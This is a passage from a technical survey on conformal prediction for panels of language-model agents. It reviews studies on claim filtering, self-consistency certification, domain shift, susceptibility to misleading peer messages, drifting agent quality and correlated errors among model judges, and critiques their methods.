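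The researchers tested the filter on existing answers, mainly from GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, in three datasets: medical questions (MedLFQA), biographies (WikiBio) and questions from experts in various fields (ExpertQA). They compared it with two earlier methods. Mohri and Hashimoto's uses one threshold for all answers, and Cherian, Gibbs and Candès's adapts the threshold to features of each answer. These are averages over 30 trials at a 90% target:

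| | One threshold: coverage | Claims kept | Adapted threshold: coverage | Claims kept | Noh and colleagues: coverage | Claims kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedLFQA | 90% | 2% | 90% | 31% | 90% | 50% |
| WikiBio | 90% | 1% | 89% | 11% | 90% | 25% |
| ExpertQA | 91% | 13% | 85% | 17% | 90% | 15% |

On the first two datasets, the methods have nearly the same coverage but keep very different shares of the claims. All of them can reach the target coverage by deleting enough text, so coverage alone is little help in choosing between them.

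At an 80% target on MedLFQA, the single threshold covered 84% of the answers with a low risk of false claims but only 73% of those with a high risk. Calibrating a separate threshold for each group changed coverage to 79% and 80%, respectively. The single threshold would have met the target overall while falling short on the high-risk answers, where filtering matters most.

The ExpertQA comparison needs some caution because it partly reflects how the researchers implemented the older, single-threshold method. That method covered 91% of answers whether the target was 80%, 90% or 95%. Ties between scores can push coverage above a target, but they cannot explain the shortfall at 95% if the implementation is correct and the items are exchangeable. One possible cause is that some false claims had the highest possible rating, so no available threshold could remove them.

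*Calibration Is Not Verification* (Rahali, Wang and Liu, 2026) reports a harsher result for a filter based on agreement. Several agents answer a question, another model merges their answers, and the method scores each claim in the merged text by how strongly the agents' answers support it. For each calibration answer, the method records the score of the best-supported false or unverifiable claim. The threshold must exclude that claim in at least a fraction 1 − α of answers. In a biography with dozens of claims, a single mistake shared by the agents is enough to force a strict threshold.

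Across 300 random splits of 125 biography prompts, the filter exceeded all six targets on average. But it kept only 1.7–9.8% of the supported claims and left 30–75% of the answers empty. An empty answer counts as a success because it contains no false claim. At a 90% target, the filter kept 3.1% of supported claims, compared with 0.9% when it used the best single agent's support. On a medical dataset, by contrast, it kept 37.3% of the supported claims, and 89.8% of the filtered answers contained no unsupported claim.

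The 3.1% is close to the 1% that Noh and colleagues found for the single-threshold method on biographies. That method also represents a whole answer by its worst claim, which suggests that how an answer is summarised matters as well as the number of agents. The two experiments differ in too many other ways for a firm conclusion. For example, Noh and colleagues ask the models to judge each claim directly, whereas Rahali and colleagues check whether the agents happened to mention it, so a correct fact that only one agent knows gets little support.

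They also tried to rank claims better by making a model choose between a claim and near-miss alternatives, such as a different date or place. In a test on a balanced set of biography claims, separate from the main experiment, the model relied on its memory alone. This method ranked a random supported claim above a random unsupported one 52% of the time, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing. Agreement between agents did so 69% of the time, and combining the two signals lowered this to 65%.

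### Repeated calls to one system

*Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (Mouzouni, 2026) builds the panel from a single system. The system answers the same question several times, for example ten, and the method groups answers that mean the same thing and ranks the groups by frequency. The score of the correct answer is its rank, so it is 1 if the most frequent answer is correct. No agent has to state a probability, so the method suits free-text answers and commercial systems that return only text.

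The main output is the *reliability level*, one number for each system and task. Out of n calibration items, it is the number on which the most frequent answer is correct, divided by n+1. With 95 correct out of 100, it is 95/101, or 94.1%. A person can find it by checking only the most frequent answer to each of 50 to 100 random questions. In experiments with five models and five benchmarks, GPT-4.1 reached 94.6% on grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) and 96.8% on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. The smaller GPT-4.1-nano reached 89.8% on GSM8K and 66.5% on MMLU, an older exam benchmark.

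Mouzouni's reliability level is the accuracy of the most frequent answer on the calibration items, multiplied by n/(n+1), although Mouzouni distinguishes it from accuracy. The rank proof doesn't establish the claimed guarantee that deployment at this level gives at least this much coverage, because the proof requires the user to fix α beforehand, and here α is computed from the calibration data. The reliability level is slightly below the true accuracy on average, but for a single calibration batch it can easily be above it. If the most frequent answer is correct on 90% of all questions, a batch of 50 independent items gives a reliability level above 90% about 43% of the time.

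The method also has a limit that multiple-choice panels do not. If the correct answer never appears among the samples, no set built from them can contain it. When this happens on 15% of questions, coverage can't exceed 85%, whatever α the user chooses. Mouzouni attributes every shortfall in coverage to such items and reports coverage of at least 93% on the items that the model can solve. This diagnosis is useful after the fact, but a user with a new question can't tell whether the model can solve it. Users most need to detect the items on which a system repeats the same wrong answer ten times.

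### Fact verification with an error budget

*Controlling Uncertainty and Hallucination Risk in Multi-Agent Fact Verification* (Kostka and Chudziak, Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, 2026) starts from the same concern as Wang and colleagues, that agents with shared biases can agree on a falsehood. But it limits a different quantity, the expected *false discovery rate*, which is the share of false claims among those that the system accepts. The two claim filters would count an answer with one false claim among 50 as a failure, but such an answer adds little to the false discovery rate.

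The method first lowers the confidence score of any claim on which the agents disagree. It then chooses the cut-off with a procedure called Learn-Then-Test, which tests the hypothesis that the error rate is above the budget at each candidate cut-off, and permits only those for which the hypothesis is rejected on the calibration data. With a budget of 2%, the system's recall, the share of true claims it accepts, was 71.7%, compared with 47.4% for simpler baselines. This is a large gain in usefulness, but recall does not show whether the error rate stayed within the budget.

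The penalty also does not address the problem that motivates the paper, which is false beliefs that agents share. The agents do not disagree about such a claim, so it keeps its high score. Only the calibration step can protect against these errors. If they are common in the calibration data, few cut-offs will pass the test, and the system will accept fewer claims, true or false. The penalty probably helps because it lowers the scores of other false claims, which lets the procedure choose a less strict cut-off.

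### Common findings and untested conditions

All these designs use agreement or confidence to rank answers, and labelled items to decide how far to trust the ranking. Better scores make the output more useful by giving smaller sets, more retained claims or higher recall. Shared mistakes make it less useful in every design. In law exams they lead to a shortlist of seven options, and in Rahali and colleagues' biography experiment they leave almost no text.

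None of these results comes from questions that a running system received after calibration, while topics drifted and providers updated their models. Wang and colleagues also used no human reviewers, so it is unknown whether people would choose correctly from the shortlists or be misled when the panel's unanimous wrong answer is at the top.

Only Noh and colleagues tested the exchangeability assumption. In an additional experiment, they put more of the easy medical questions in the calibration set and more of the hard ones in the test set. Coverage in the three risk groups fell to between 65% and 77%, below the 80% target.

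## Experiments that calibrate under one condition and test under another

Deliberately calibrating under one condition and testing under another shows how losing exchangeability affects coverage. The rank proof no longer applies, so coverage may fall, as it did when Noh and colleagues tested on harder questions, but it can also stay on target or rise.

An experiment that calibrates under one condition and tests under another needs a control that runs the same pipeline under matched conditions. If coverage is 90% in the control and lower under the mismatch, a faulty implementation is unlikely to have caused the drop. The result still applies only to the mismatch and models tested. For example, a panel of agents may keep its coverage when the subject changes but lose it when a prompt changes.

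### A change of subject

Kumar and colleagues ran an early test of this kind in 2023, using LLaMA-13B and 16 subjects from the MMLU exam benchmark. They calibrated on half of the questions in one subject, measured coverage in another, and averaged over 100 random splits. At a 90% target, coverage stayed close to 90% when the calibration and test questions came from the same subject. When the threshold was calibrated on high-school computer science, coverage in business ethics was about 83%. Coverage deviated less from the target between subjects with similar content and accuracy, such as anatomy, clinical knowledge and high-school biology.

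The likely reason is that the computer-science threshold was too strict for business ethics. Under matched calibration, reaching 90% coverage required sets averaging 3.4 of the four options in business ethics, compared with 3.2 in high-school computer science and between 3.2 and 3.3 in the other three subjects.

Kumar and colleagues suggest that the deviations may be small because the model's probabilities are fairly accurate. But accurate probabilities do not guarantee coverage in a new subject. Suppose the probabilities are accurate and a threshold keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.10. If the model gives one option 0.91 and the other three 0.03 each, the set contains the correct answer 91% of the time. If it gives one option 0.73 and the others 0.09 each, coverage is only 73%. Coverage carries over when the correct answers' scores have a similar distribution in both subjects.

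The 83% coverage, seven points below 90% in one of 240 ordered pairs of subjects, could also be partly chance. Some subjects may have only about 100 questions, and with so few, coverage would typically deviate from 90% by about four points even between two subjects with identical score distributions. Repeating the split 100 times does not remove this error, because every split reuses the same questions.

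*Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* reports a much larger version of the test, in which each of 16 open models was calibrated on one MMLU subject and tested on another, for all 272 ordered pairs of 17 subjects. There were 10,000 questions, or about 590 per subject, so chance typically moves coverage by only about two percentage points. Every model had pairs with coverage well below the 90% target.

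For several models, even the median pair had coverage below 90%, which the researchers interpret as a failure on more than half of the pairs. The pairs with very low coverage are better evidence of failure than the median, because opposite errors can keep the median fairly close to 90% even when the subjects differ greatly. If law is harder than marketing, for example, a threshold from marketing covers law too rarely, and one from law covers marketing too often. Even without any shift, about half of the pairs would land slightly below the target by chance. Reweighting the calibration questions towards the new subject raised the median coverage for all 16 models and made the sets modestly larger.

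A better score can also reduce the loss of coverage. In *Beyond Surface Statistics*, Wang, Kuang and colleagues (2026) built one from a language model's internal states. They measure, at every layer, how much the question raises the probability the model assigns to its own answer, and combine this with the answer's frequency among 50 samples. On MMLU-Pro, with calibration and test questions from different disciplines, an earlier method that uses only the model's outputs missed the correct answer 14.4% of the time, with 2.17 options per set. The new score missed it 11.9% of the time, with 1.80 options per set. Loosening the threshold would have reduced misses only by enlarging the sets, so the new score must rank the answers better. Wang, Kuang and colleagues do not claim that it restores the guarantee, and it requires access to the model's internals, which most commercial providers do not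 give.

None of these experiments calibrated a debating panel, but the Conformal Social Choice results suggest that a change of subject could lower a panel's coverage by much more than seven points. At α = 0.05, that panel's threshold for mathematics was a pooled probability of 26%. In law, the panel was unanimously wrong on 29% of the questions, and the correct option will rarely reach 26% when all three agents favour another. If a user applied the mathematics threshold to law, coverage would probably be nearer 70% than the promised 95%.

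### Peers who agree on a wrong answer

The questions can also stay the same while the agents score them differently. Hu and Su tested this in a September 2026 study. They calibrated four small open models (Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B) on the answers each gave alone. They then showed the models the same kind of questions with six one-line messages from invented peers, each naming an option without giving reasons. The questions came from TruthfulQA and ARC-Challenge, a science benchmark, and the scores used the models' internal probabilities for each option.

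| Messages from peers | Coverage at a 90% target | Coverage at a 95% target |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 95.0% |
| All name the same wrong answer | 73.9% | 86.4% |
| Mixed | 94.2% | 98.9% |
| All name the correct answer | 94.1% | 99.8% |

Each figure is an average over three sets of messages. At the 90% target, coverage with wrong peers varied by less than one percentage point between the sets. But all three sets used the same questions and the same solo answers from the models, so they don't show whether coverage would be as stable with other questions or models. Giving one of the peers an institutional title, such as lab supervisor, hardly changed the result (74.6%).

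Hu and Su also counted the items on which this score-mechanism shift moved the correct answer across the threshold. In one of the three runs, the wrong messages pushed the correct answer out of the set on 19.8% of items and brought it in on 3.2%, so coverage fell 16.6 points, from 90.1% to 73.5%.

The four models shared one threshold, which kept any option with a probability of at least about 0.04%. The wrong messages therefore pushed the correct answer's probability below about 0.04% on nearly one item in five. The low threshold may also explain why mixed messages helped, adding the correct answer to the prediction set on 6.1% of items and removing it on 2.0%. Disagreement among peers could make a model less confident in its preferred option, and a small drop in confidence may be enough to raise an excluded correct answer above the threshold.

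These opposite effects can cancel in the average. Suppose a user calibrates agents on solo answers and then lets them read their peers, who unanimously name the correct answer on 80% of questions and a wrong one on 20%. If the peers' correctness is unrelated to question difficulty, average coverage is 0.8 × 94.1% + 0.2 × 73.9%, or about 90%. A user who checked only the average would miss that coverage is 74% on questions where the peers are wrong.

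### Differences between models and between items

The models reacted very differently to the wrong messages. Hu and Su also gave each model its own threshold, which allows a fairer comparison:

| Model | Answers that switched to the peers' | Average fall in the correct answer's probability | Coverage, shared threshold | Coverage, own threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 16% | 0.15 | 91% | 90% |
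| Mistral-7B | 31% | 0.23 | 68% | 74% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49% | 0.38 | 99% | 72% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 76% | 0.75 | 38% | 61% |

Llama appears to keep its coverage under the shared threshold because it rarely gives the correct answer a probability near zero. When it answered alone, this probability was below 0.1% on only 1.7% of items, compared with 12–21% for the other models. Llama's own threshold is therefore much stricter, at about 1.3%. Average coverage across the four models is about 74% in both columns, so the shared threshold changed which models lost coverage but did not cause the overall loss.

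High confidence did not prevent a loss of coverage. Gemma and Qwen were about equally confident in the correct answer when they answered alone, but Gemma kept its coverage while Qwen lost 29 points. The much larger Qwen2.5-32B was the most confident model, and its coverage fell to 63%. How often a model switched to its peers' answer predicted the loss better, and a user can measure this before choosing a model.

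Hu and Su also checked whether switching on one type of task predicts coverage on another. The relationship was in the expected direction in 35 of 42 comparisons between task types. They report a very small p-value, but it overstates the evidence because all 42 comparisons use the same six models and are therefore far from independent.

The figures for single models are also imprecise. Each model answered 300 questions in the first run, which leaves about 150 for calibration. In the version of that run with an institutional title, Qwen's coverage had a standard deviation of 16.5 points across splits, and Mistral's coverage was 81% instead of 74%. The loss of coverage depends on the target. At a 95% target, with a separate threshold for each model, coverage was about 90% for Qwen and 88% for Mistral. At a 99% target the loss disappeared, but only because the sets contained nearly every option.

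To study the effect on a panel, Hu and Su averaged the four models' probabilities and calibrated the average as one system. Wrong peers lowered its coverage from 90.1% to 75.7%. They then grouped the items by the pooled probability of the correct answer before any messages arrived:

| Items, from lowest to highest probability | Coverage without peers | Coverage with wrong peers |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest 10% | 13.4% | 23.6% |
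| 10–20% | 87.3% | 47.4% |
| 20–40% | 100% | 70.7% |
| 40–70% | 100% | 84.3% |
| Highest 30% | 100% | 97.3% |

The second row contains the items on which the panel was just confident enough for the set to include the correct answer. Coverage on these items nearly halved, although it varied by about 20 points between splits. They are only a tenth of the total, so they account for about 4 of the 14.4 points of overall loss. Most of the loss comes from items whose correct answers had seemed safely above the threshold.

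Coverage rose in the first row because the panel had given those correct answers almost no probability before the messages. The messages lowered the probability of the panel's own wrong choice, and on most of these items some of that probability went to the correct answer.

Pooling did not cancel the shift, because all four models read the same messages and moved in the same direction. The prediction sets can also shrink to only the peers' wrong answer, so a system that acts on single-answer sets will sometimes act on that answer instead of escalating.

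### Possible repairs and their limits

Reweighting by question cannot repair this loss, because the mix of questions has not changed. Knowing which questions would come with wrong messages would not help either, because a weight that depends only on the question is the same with and without messages.

Treating the transcript as part of the input does not help by itself, because a calibration set of solo answers contains no transcripts to reweight. The user would first have to collect calibration items that include peer messages, and the messages agents receive during use would have to come from a stable source.

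Recalibrating the pooled system on answers given after the wrong messages restored coverage to 90%. In the second group of the table, coverage rose from 47% to 84%. The threshold on pooled probability fell from 10.3% to 0.9%, and the average set grew from 2.4 to 3.1 of the four options. The larger sets raised coverage even though the models were still as easily misled.

The loss is not limited to the two main benchmarks. In runs with six models and seven types of task, wrong peers lowered average coverage to 69.8%. Compared with coverage on the same tasks without peers, the loss was about 12 points on ARC-Challenge, 15 on TruthfulQA and 25 on MMLU-Pro. (Hu and Su report only 5 points for ARC-Challenge because they subtract from the 90% target, but coverage without peers was almost 97%.)

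If a panel calibrates on finished debates, as Conformal Social Choice does, its calibration scores already include the agents' ordinary effect on one another, so the 16-point loss does not apply. A similar loss could occur if that effect became stronger after calibration, for example because a provider updated one agent and it began to defend wrong answers more confidently.

The test condition is also extreme, since every question came with six unanimous wrong opinions. If this happened on a tenth of typical questions, average coverage would fall by about 1.6 points. Real agents also give reasons, which might make a wrong majority more persuasive or easier to recognize as wrong. The main experiments used 2024 models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and current models may react differently. Hu and Su also mention a similar drop when models write down their probabilities, as the agents in Conformal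 Social Choice do, but they report no figures.

### Agents whose quality changes over time

Providers keep releasing new versions of their models, so scores from before a release may not resemble those after it. Gao, Wang and Yu (2026), in *Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification for Continuous AI Agent Evaluation*, tracked 50 AI products, such as the coding tools Claude Code and Cline. Each item is one product at one hour rather than an exam question, and the product's quality score some hours later serves as the correct answer.

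The quality score is 35% benchmark results, 25% adoption, 20% public sentiment and 20% the health of the surrounding software project. *AgentPulse* (2026) describes a data collection with the same four factors and 50 agents. Its data come from code repositories, package registries, social platforms and benchmark leaderboards. To forecast a score, Gao and colleagues move the current value towards the average by 0.3% of the gap per hour, or about 7% per day. The nonconformity score is the size of the forecast error, so the prediction set is an interval around the forecast.

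At an 80% target, coverage was 82% one hour ahead, 81% one day ahead and 79% three days ahead. The average interval width grew from 0.016 at one hour to 0.195 at three days. The three-day width is larger than the gap in quality score between Claude Code (0.606) and SWE-agent (0.431), so the ranking could change substantially within the interval. A simpler interval based on the normal distribution had 94% coverage at one hour, far above the target, but 78% at three days, almost the same as the conformal interval.

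Good average coverage is weak evidence that the method maintains coverage after releases. Most hours are calm, so a brief drop in coverage after each release barely affects the average. Consecutive forecasts are also nearly the same measurement, because two one-day forecasts made an hour apart share 23 of their 24 hours. Gao and colleagues describe using 70% of the history for training and 30% for calibration but do not describe a separate test period, so it is hard to judge how much the test conditions differed from the calibration conditions.

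Gao and colleagues looked more closely at the release of a new version of the coding tool Windsurf. Adaptive conformal inference, which adjusts the intervals after each observed hit or miss, widened them by 35% within six hours. The intervals narrowed again over the next two days. They report that the fixed intervals lost coverage after the release, but give no figure for the loss or for the adaptive intervals' coverage during those hours. The widening therefore shows that the method reacted, but not that it reacted enough. In calm periods, the adaptive intervals were 8% wider than the fixed ones.

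Gao and colleagues report in one place that five volatile products have coverage below 75%, and in another that 11 of the 15 volatile products do. Their averages are also inconsistent. They report 80% coverage for the 35 stable products and 64.6% for the 15 volatile ones, which gives an overall average of about 75%, but they report 80.4%. They also report that calibrating the volatile products separately raised coverage for those products to 80.4%, with intervals 22% wider. An increase in coverage is plausible, but its size is uncertain.

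The 35% figure itself is of little use to a panel's user. Public sentiment and adoption make up nearly half of the quality score, so a release can change the score by attracting attention, even if the product's answers stay the same. The forecasts also get automatic feedback every hour, while a panel usually has to wait for an expert's answer, so the same method would react more slowly on a panel.

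Gao and colleagues also consider two products that work in sequence, but they tested this only in simulation. For products with uncertainties σ₁ and σ₂, they propose a total uncertainty of √(σ₁² + σ₂²) if the errors are independent and σ₁ + σ₂ in the worst case. For Claude Code (0.031) followed by the web agent Browser Use (0.065), the total is between 0.072 and 0.096. The inputs measure how much online platforms disagree about each product, so the total does not indicate how often the combined system would answer correctly.

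The simulated pipelines had correlations ρ between −0.5 and 0.9. When two errors add up, the total is √(σ₁² + σ₂² + 2ρσ₁σ₂), so the formula for independent errors gives too high a total when the correlation is negative and too low a total when it is positive. In the example, a correlation of −0.5 lowers the total to 0.056 and one of 0.5 raises it to 0.085. Gao and colleagues mistakenly warn that the independent formula gives too low a total when the correlation is negative. They expect positive correlation to be more common, so a user who assumes independence will usually underestimate the uncertainty.

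## How correlated agents' errors are, and what the correlation costs

Researchers usually find that different language models tend to fail on the same questions. A panel calibrated as a whole keeps its marginal coverage despite this correlation, but the correlation affects how much a user gains from adding agents and how much it means when they all agree.

### Nine judges from seven model families

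*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models as judges: two each from OpenAI and Meta, and one each from Anthropic, Google, Alibaba, Mistral and DeepSeek. The main task was natural language inference, in which a judge reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli used 1,000 items from each of three datasets. Each item had labels from 100 people, and their most common answer counted as correct.

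For each pair of judges, Kohli computed φ, the correlation between their errors, with an error counted as 1 and a correct answer as 0. φ is 0 if two judges err independently and 1 if they err on exactly the same items. On the main dataset, MNLI, φ ranged from 0.161 to 0.603 and averaged 0.391.

The *effective number of votes* expresses this average as a number of independent judges. The average of k independent votes has a variance of σ²/k, where σ² is the variance of one vote. Correlation multiplies that variance by 1 + (k−1)φ, so the panel's average is only as precise as the average of

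k / (1 + (k−1)φ)

independent votes. For the nine judges, this is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18. Five judges would already give 1.95, and even an unlimited number with the same average correlation could not exceed 1/0.391, or about 2.6. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves a related result for accuracy: when all pairs of models are equally correlated, adding more of them does not necessarily bring the ensemble's error down to zero.

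Kohli also simulated how accurate the majority vote would be if each judge kept its own error pattern but voted independently:

| Task | Effective votes | Panel accuracy | Best single judge | Simulated independent panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (inference) | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI (inference) | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI (choosing the likelier explanation) | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
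| RewardBench (choosing the better response) | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

On MNLI, the panel was 22 points less accurate than the simulated panel of independent judges and only 0.2 points more accurate than its own best judge. On the other tasks, the best judge beat the panel, although a user needs labelled items to find out which judge is best.

All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 MNLI items and were right on 90.9% of them. When at least one judge disagreed, the majority was right 63.1% of the time. Unanimity is still a useful signal, but the 9.1% error rate for unanimous answers is far above the roughly 0.02% that Kohli calculates for independent judges.

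### Attempts to close the gap

Choosing models from different companies lowered the correlation only slightly. Pairs from the same family had an average φ of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for pairs from different families, and the three most correlated pairs each combined models from different companies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation, at 0.603. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation from 0.391 to 0.456.

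More sophisticated aggregation helped little. On MNLI, weighting the judges by their accuracy raised the panel's accuracy only from 72.0% to 72.2%. The Dawid–Skene method, which estimates each judge's error pattern without known answers, lowered it to 70.7%. Weights based on the error correlations closed about a fifth of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than a plain majority vote on AlphaNLI.

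Kohli concludes that no weighting scheme can get a third independent vote from such a panel. This goes beyond the formula, because the effective number of votes describes only the precision of an equally weighted average. On SNLI, giving all the weight to one judge would have raised accuracy by 6.5 points.

### Limits of the nine-judge study

Three of the four tasks are inference tasks that treat the human majority's label as the truth, and some of those labels are debatable. All nine judges were wrong on 51 MNLI items, but on average 35% of the human annotators had chosen the panel's answer. But ambiguous labels can't explain the whole correlation. On the 179 items where at least 80% of annotators agreed, the effective number was still only 2.67, and RewardBench, where the labels don't depend on a vote, had the lowest value of all.

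Kohli attributes only 6.8% of the MNLI gap to shared difficulty. But the simulation measures an item's difficulty by how much the annotators disagreed, so a question that is easy for people and hard for models counts as easy. Some of the remaining gap may therefore come from shared difficulty. The figures may not apply to newer models or to long answers, because the models date from 2024 and 2025 and all four tasks have a short list of possible answers.

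### Choosing the same wrong answer

Two models can fail on the same question and still choose different wrong options. When a panel's answers are pooled, scattered errors leave every wrong option with a modest probability, while a shared error can give one wrong option nearly all the probability.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong option when both are wrong. On the Helm leaderboard, which has 71 models and four-option questions, pairs did so about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if each model picked a wrong option at random. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, which has 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, pairs did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

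Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for company, architecture and size. Errors in the answer key could explain part of this pattern, because accurate models would agree on the true answer and all be marked wrong. Some wrong options are also more tempting than others, so even models trained separately would not choose among them at random.

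*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports similar consequences. The models that failed on a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, and at least one model was right on 98.4%. A prediction set could recover some of the correct answers that the vote misses, because an option backed by only one of 15 models can still have a pooled probability of about 6%. But the set may also contain the popular wrong option.

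### Newer models and more diverse panels

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested three more recent models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. Each model chose the better response in each of 400 pairs from RewardBench 2, the successor to the benchmark Kohli used. The models were 91–93% accurate, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, which makes the three worth 1.41 independent votes. Five small open models were less accurate (66% on average), but their errors were also less correlated (0.20).

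The reference labels may account for part of the 0.56. Kohli avoided RewardBench 2 because language models helped produce some of its labels. Suppose several judges err independently on 5% of pairs, and 3% of the labels are wrong. On the mislabelled pairs, the judges who choose correctly are all counted as wrong. Each judge then appears about 92% accurate, and their errors appear to have a correlation of 0.33 even though they are independent.

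Mixing strong and weak models reduced the correlation. The errors of a strong judge and a small open one had an average correlation of 0.07. A panel of six strong judges and five small ones had 3.83 effective votes, compared with 1.88 for the six strong judges alone. But on these pairs the eleven-judge panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, while the three-judge panel, with only 1.41 effective votes, was right 93.3% of the time. A panel whose errors are more independent can still be less accurate because its members make more errors.

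The effective number can even rise while the majority decision gets worse. Hossain and colleagues kept the votes of ten judges fixed and reversed up to 20% of the reference labels. They chose pairs where one group of judges already supported the response that the reversal would make wrong. The majority decisions became less reliable, but the measured correlation fell from 0.22 to 0.07 and the effective number rose from 3.4 to 6.0. A group of judges who make the same errors can outvote the others without raising the average correlation.

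Ning Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, gives the strongest evidence for diverse panels. Liu had four models from different families solve each problem separately, then took the most common answer. The average error correlation was 0.68 between repeated samples of one model, 0.52 between models from one family and 0.47 across families. By the formula above, four samples of one model are equivalent to 1.3 independent votes, and four models from different families to 1.7. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, the four models reached 70.0%, while 32 samples of a single model reached 43.3%. The test has only 30 problems, and Liu notes that the vote does not beat the best member when the models differ greatly in strength.

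The reliability of unanimous answers also depended on the subject. When all four models agreed, they were right 99.5% of the time on the MATH-500 benchmark but only 76.9% on graduate science questions (GPQA) and 70.2% on MMLU-Pro. The last two figures may be too low, because the panel's overall accuracy on MMLU-Pro was 46%, whereas Wang and colleagues' panel reached at least 66% in each of eight MMLU-Pro subjects. If faulty grading explains the difference, it would also have marked correct unanimous answers wrong, making them look like shared errors.

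Larger comparisons suggest that a majority vote seldom beats the panel's best member. Donghwan Kim (2026), in *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, formed all 4,060 panels of three from 30 models and tested them on MMLU-Pro questions. The majority vote beat the best member in 10% of the panels, or 19% when Kim chose the best member using separate questions. Among panels of similar ability, those with more shared errors gained less from voting, but the association was modest.

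### Two panels with the same guarantee

A constructed example shows what a panel loses to correlated errors after conformal calibration. Each agent ranks four options and gives them probabilities of 0.90, 0.07, 0.02 and 0.01, from first to last. The correct answer is its first choice on 87% of questions, its second on 6%, its third on 4% and its last on 3%. One panel has three copies of the same agent, which always give identical answers. The other has three equally accurate agents that err independently, with wrong first choices spread evenly over the wrong options. The user calibrates each panel on its pooled probabilities at α = 0.10, with a very large calibration set.

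Pooling the copies' probabilities gives the same probabilities as one model. The first choice is correct only 87% of the time, so the threshold has to be loose enough to include second choices too. Every set then contains two options, and coverage is 93%.

With the independent models, at least two of the three agents choose the correct answer on 0.87³ + 3 × 0.87² × 0.13 = 95.4% of questions. On those questions, the correct answer's pooled probability is at least (0.90 + 0.90 + 0.01)/3 = 0.603, so the threshold can stay at that level. An option that only one agent ranks first cannot reach it, so the set contains the majority's answer, or nothing if all three agents disagree.

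The middle column shows a third panel, whose agents give identical answers on a random half of the questions and independent answers on the rest. This makes their error correlation 0.5, roughly what Hossain et al. and Liu measured for strong models.

| | Three copies | Partly correlated models | Independent models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error correlation | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Effective votes | 1 | 1.5 | 3 |
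| Pooled probability needed to stay in the set | 7% | 60.3% | 60.3% |
| Coverage | 93.0% | 91.2% | 95.4% |
| Sets with one answer | 0% | 98.5% | 97.0% |
| Accuracy of those answers | – | 92.6% | 98.3% |
| Questions escalated | 100% | 1.5% | 3.0% |

All three panels meet the 90% coverage target. But if the system acts only when the prediction set contains a single answer, it sends every question to a human with the panel of copies, and 3% of questions with the independent panel.

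The partly correlated panel escalates few questions, but 7.4% of its automatic answers are wrong, compared with 1.7% for the independent models. Its shared errors still fit within the 10% of misses that α allows, so the threshold does not have to change. In this example, the threshold drops and the sets grow only when the correlation exceeds about 0.64. A user who looks only at coverage and set size could therefore overlook considerable correlation.

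Real copies are less extreme because repeated samples from one model differ somewhat. Real agents' confidence also varies from question to question, which helps the procedure produce short sets for easy questions and longer sets for hard ones.

Accuracy has a similar effect on single models' sets. *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) tested Qwen and Jais in 24 settings, and coverage was always within 0.6 percentage points of the target. At a 90% target on English questions, Qwen's sets contained 63% of the options on average, while the sets from Jais, which was less accurate, contained 86%. When Qwen's set contained only one option, that option was right 86.7% of the time in English and 78.1% in Arabic, below the 90% coverage of all its sets.

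### Coverage, unanimity and changes that affect every agent

The rank proof holds even when agents are correlated, so a jointly calibrated panel keeps its marginal coverage, though correlation can change the coverage of merged sets. Correlation also affects significance tests that count each vote as a separate observation. Hossain and colleagues tested whether ten judges significantly preferred one system's responses over another's on samples of 100 pairs. On one task, the result was significant in 79% of samples when the 1,000 votes were treated as independent, and in 52% when each pair was treated as one observation.

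Correlation makes unanimity weaker evidence for someone who reads only the panel's answer. In the constructed example, a unanimous answer is right 99.96% of the time if the models are independent, 92% if their error correlation is 0.5, and 87% if they are copies of one another.

Coverage itself can fall when a shared cause of error appears after calibration, as in the earlier example of the outdated database. Suppose each of the three independent models becomes confidently wrong on a further 10% of questions. If each model has a separate fault that affects different questions, the other two models can often still bring the correct answer above the threshold, and coverage falls from 95.4% to 89.5%. If one common cause affects the same 10% of questions for every model, the correct answer never reaches the threshold on those questions, and coverage falls to 85.8%. Each model loses the same amount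 of accuracy in both cases, but pooling reduces the loss of coverage only when the faults are separate. The false peer messages in Hu and Su's experiment were a common cause of this kind.

Agents whose errors have a low correlation on the calibration set can still fail together later. The three models in the example erred independently until the common cause appeared, so the calibration data could not have shown this risk. To judge it, a user has to know what the agents share, such as a search tool, database, prompt or provider, and test the panel with that component changed.

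## How to read a reported coverage or miscoverage figure

Coverage of 93% against a target of 95% may mean very little. The gap may come from an unlucky draw of items, reused data, changed conditions, or reporting on a group of items selected afterwards. Chance is worth checking first, because the usual size of chance variation depends only on α and the numbers of calibration and test items.

### How far chance moves coverage

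The 90% guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets a user might have drawn. The user draws only one, and the coverage of the threshold computed from it can be above or below 90%.

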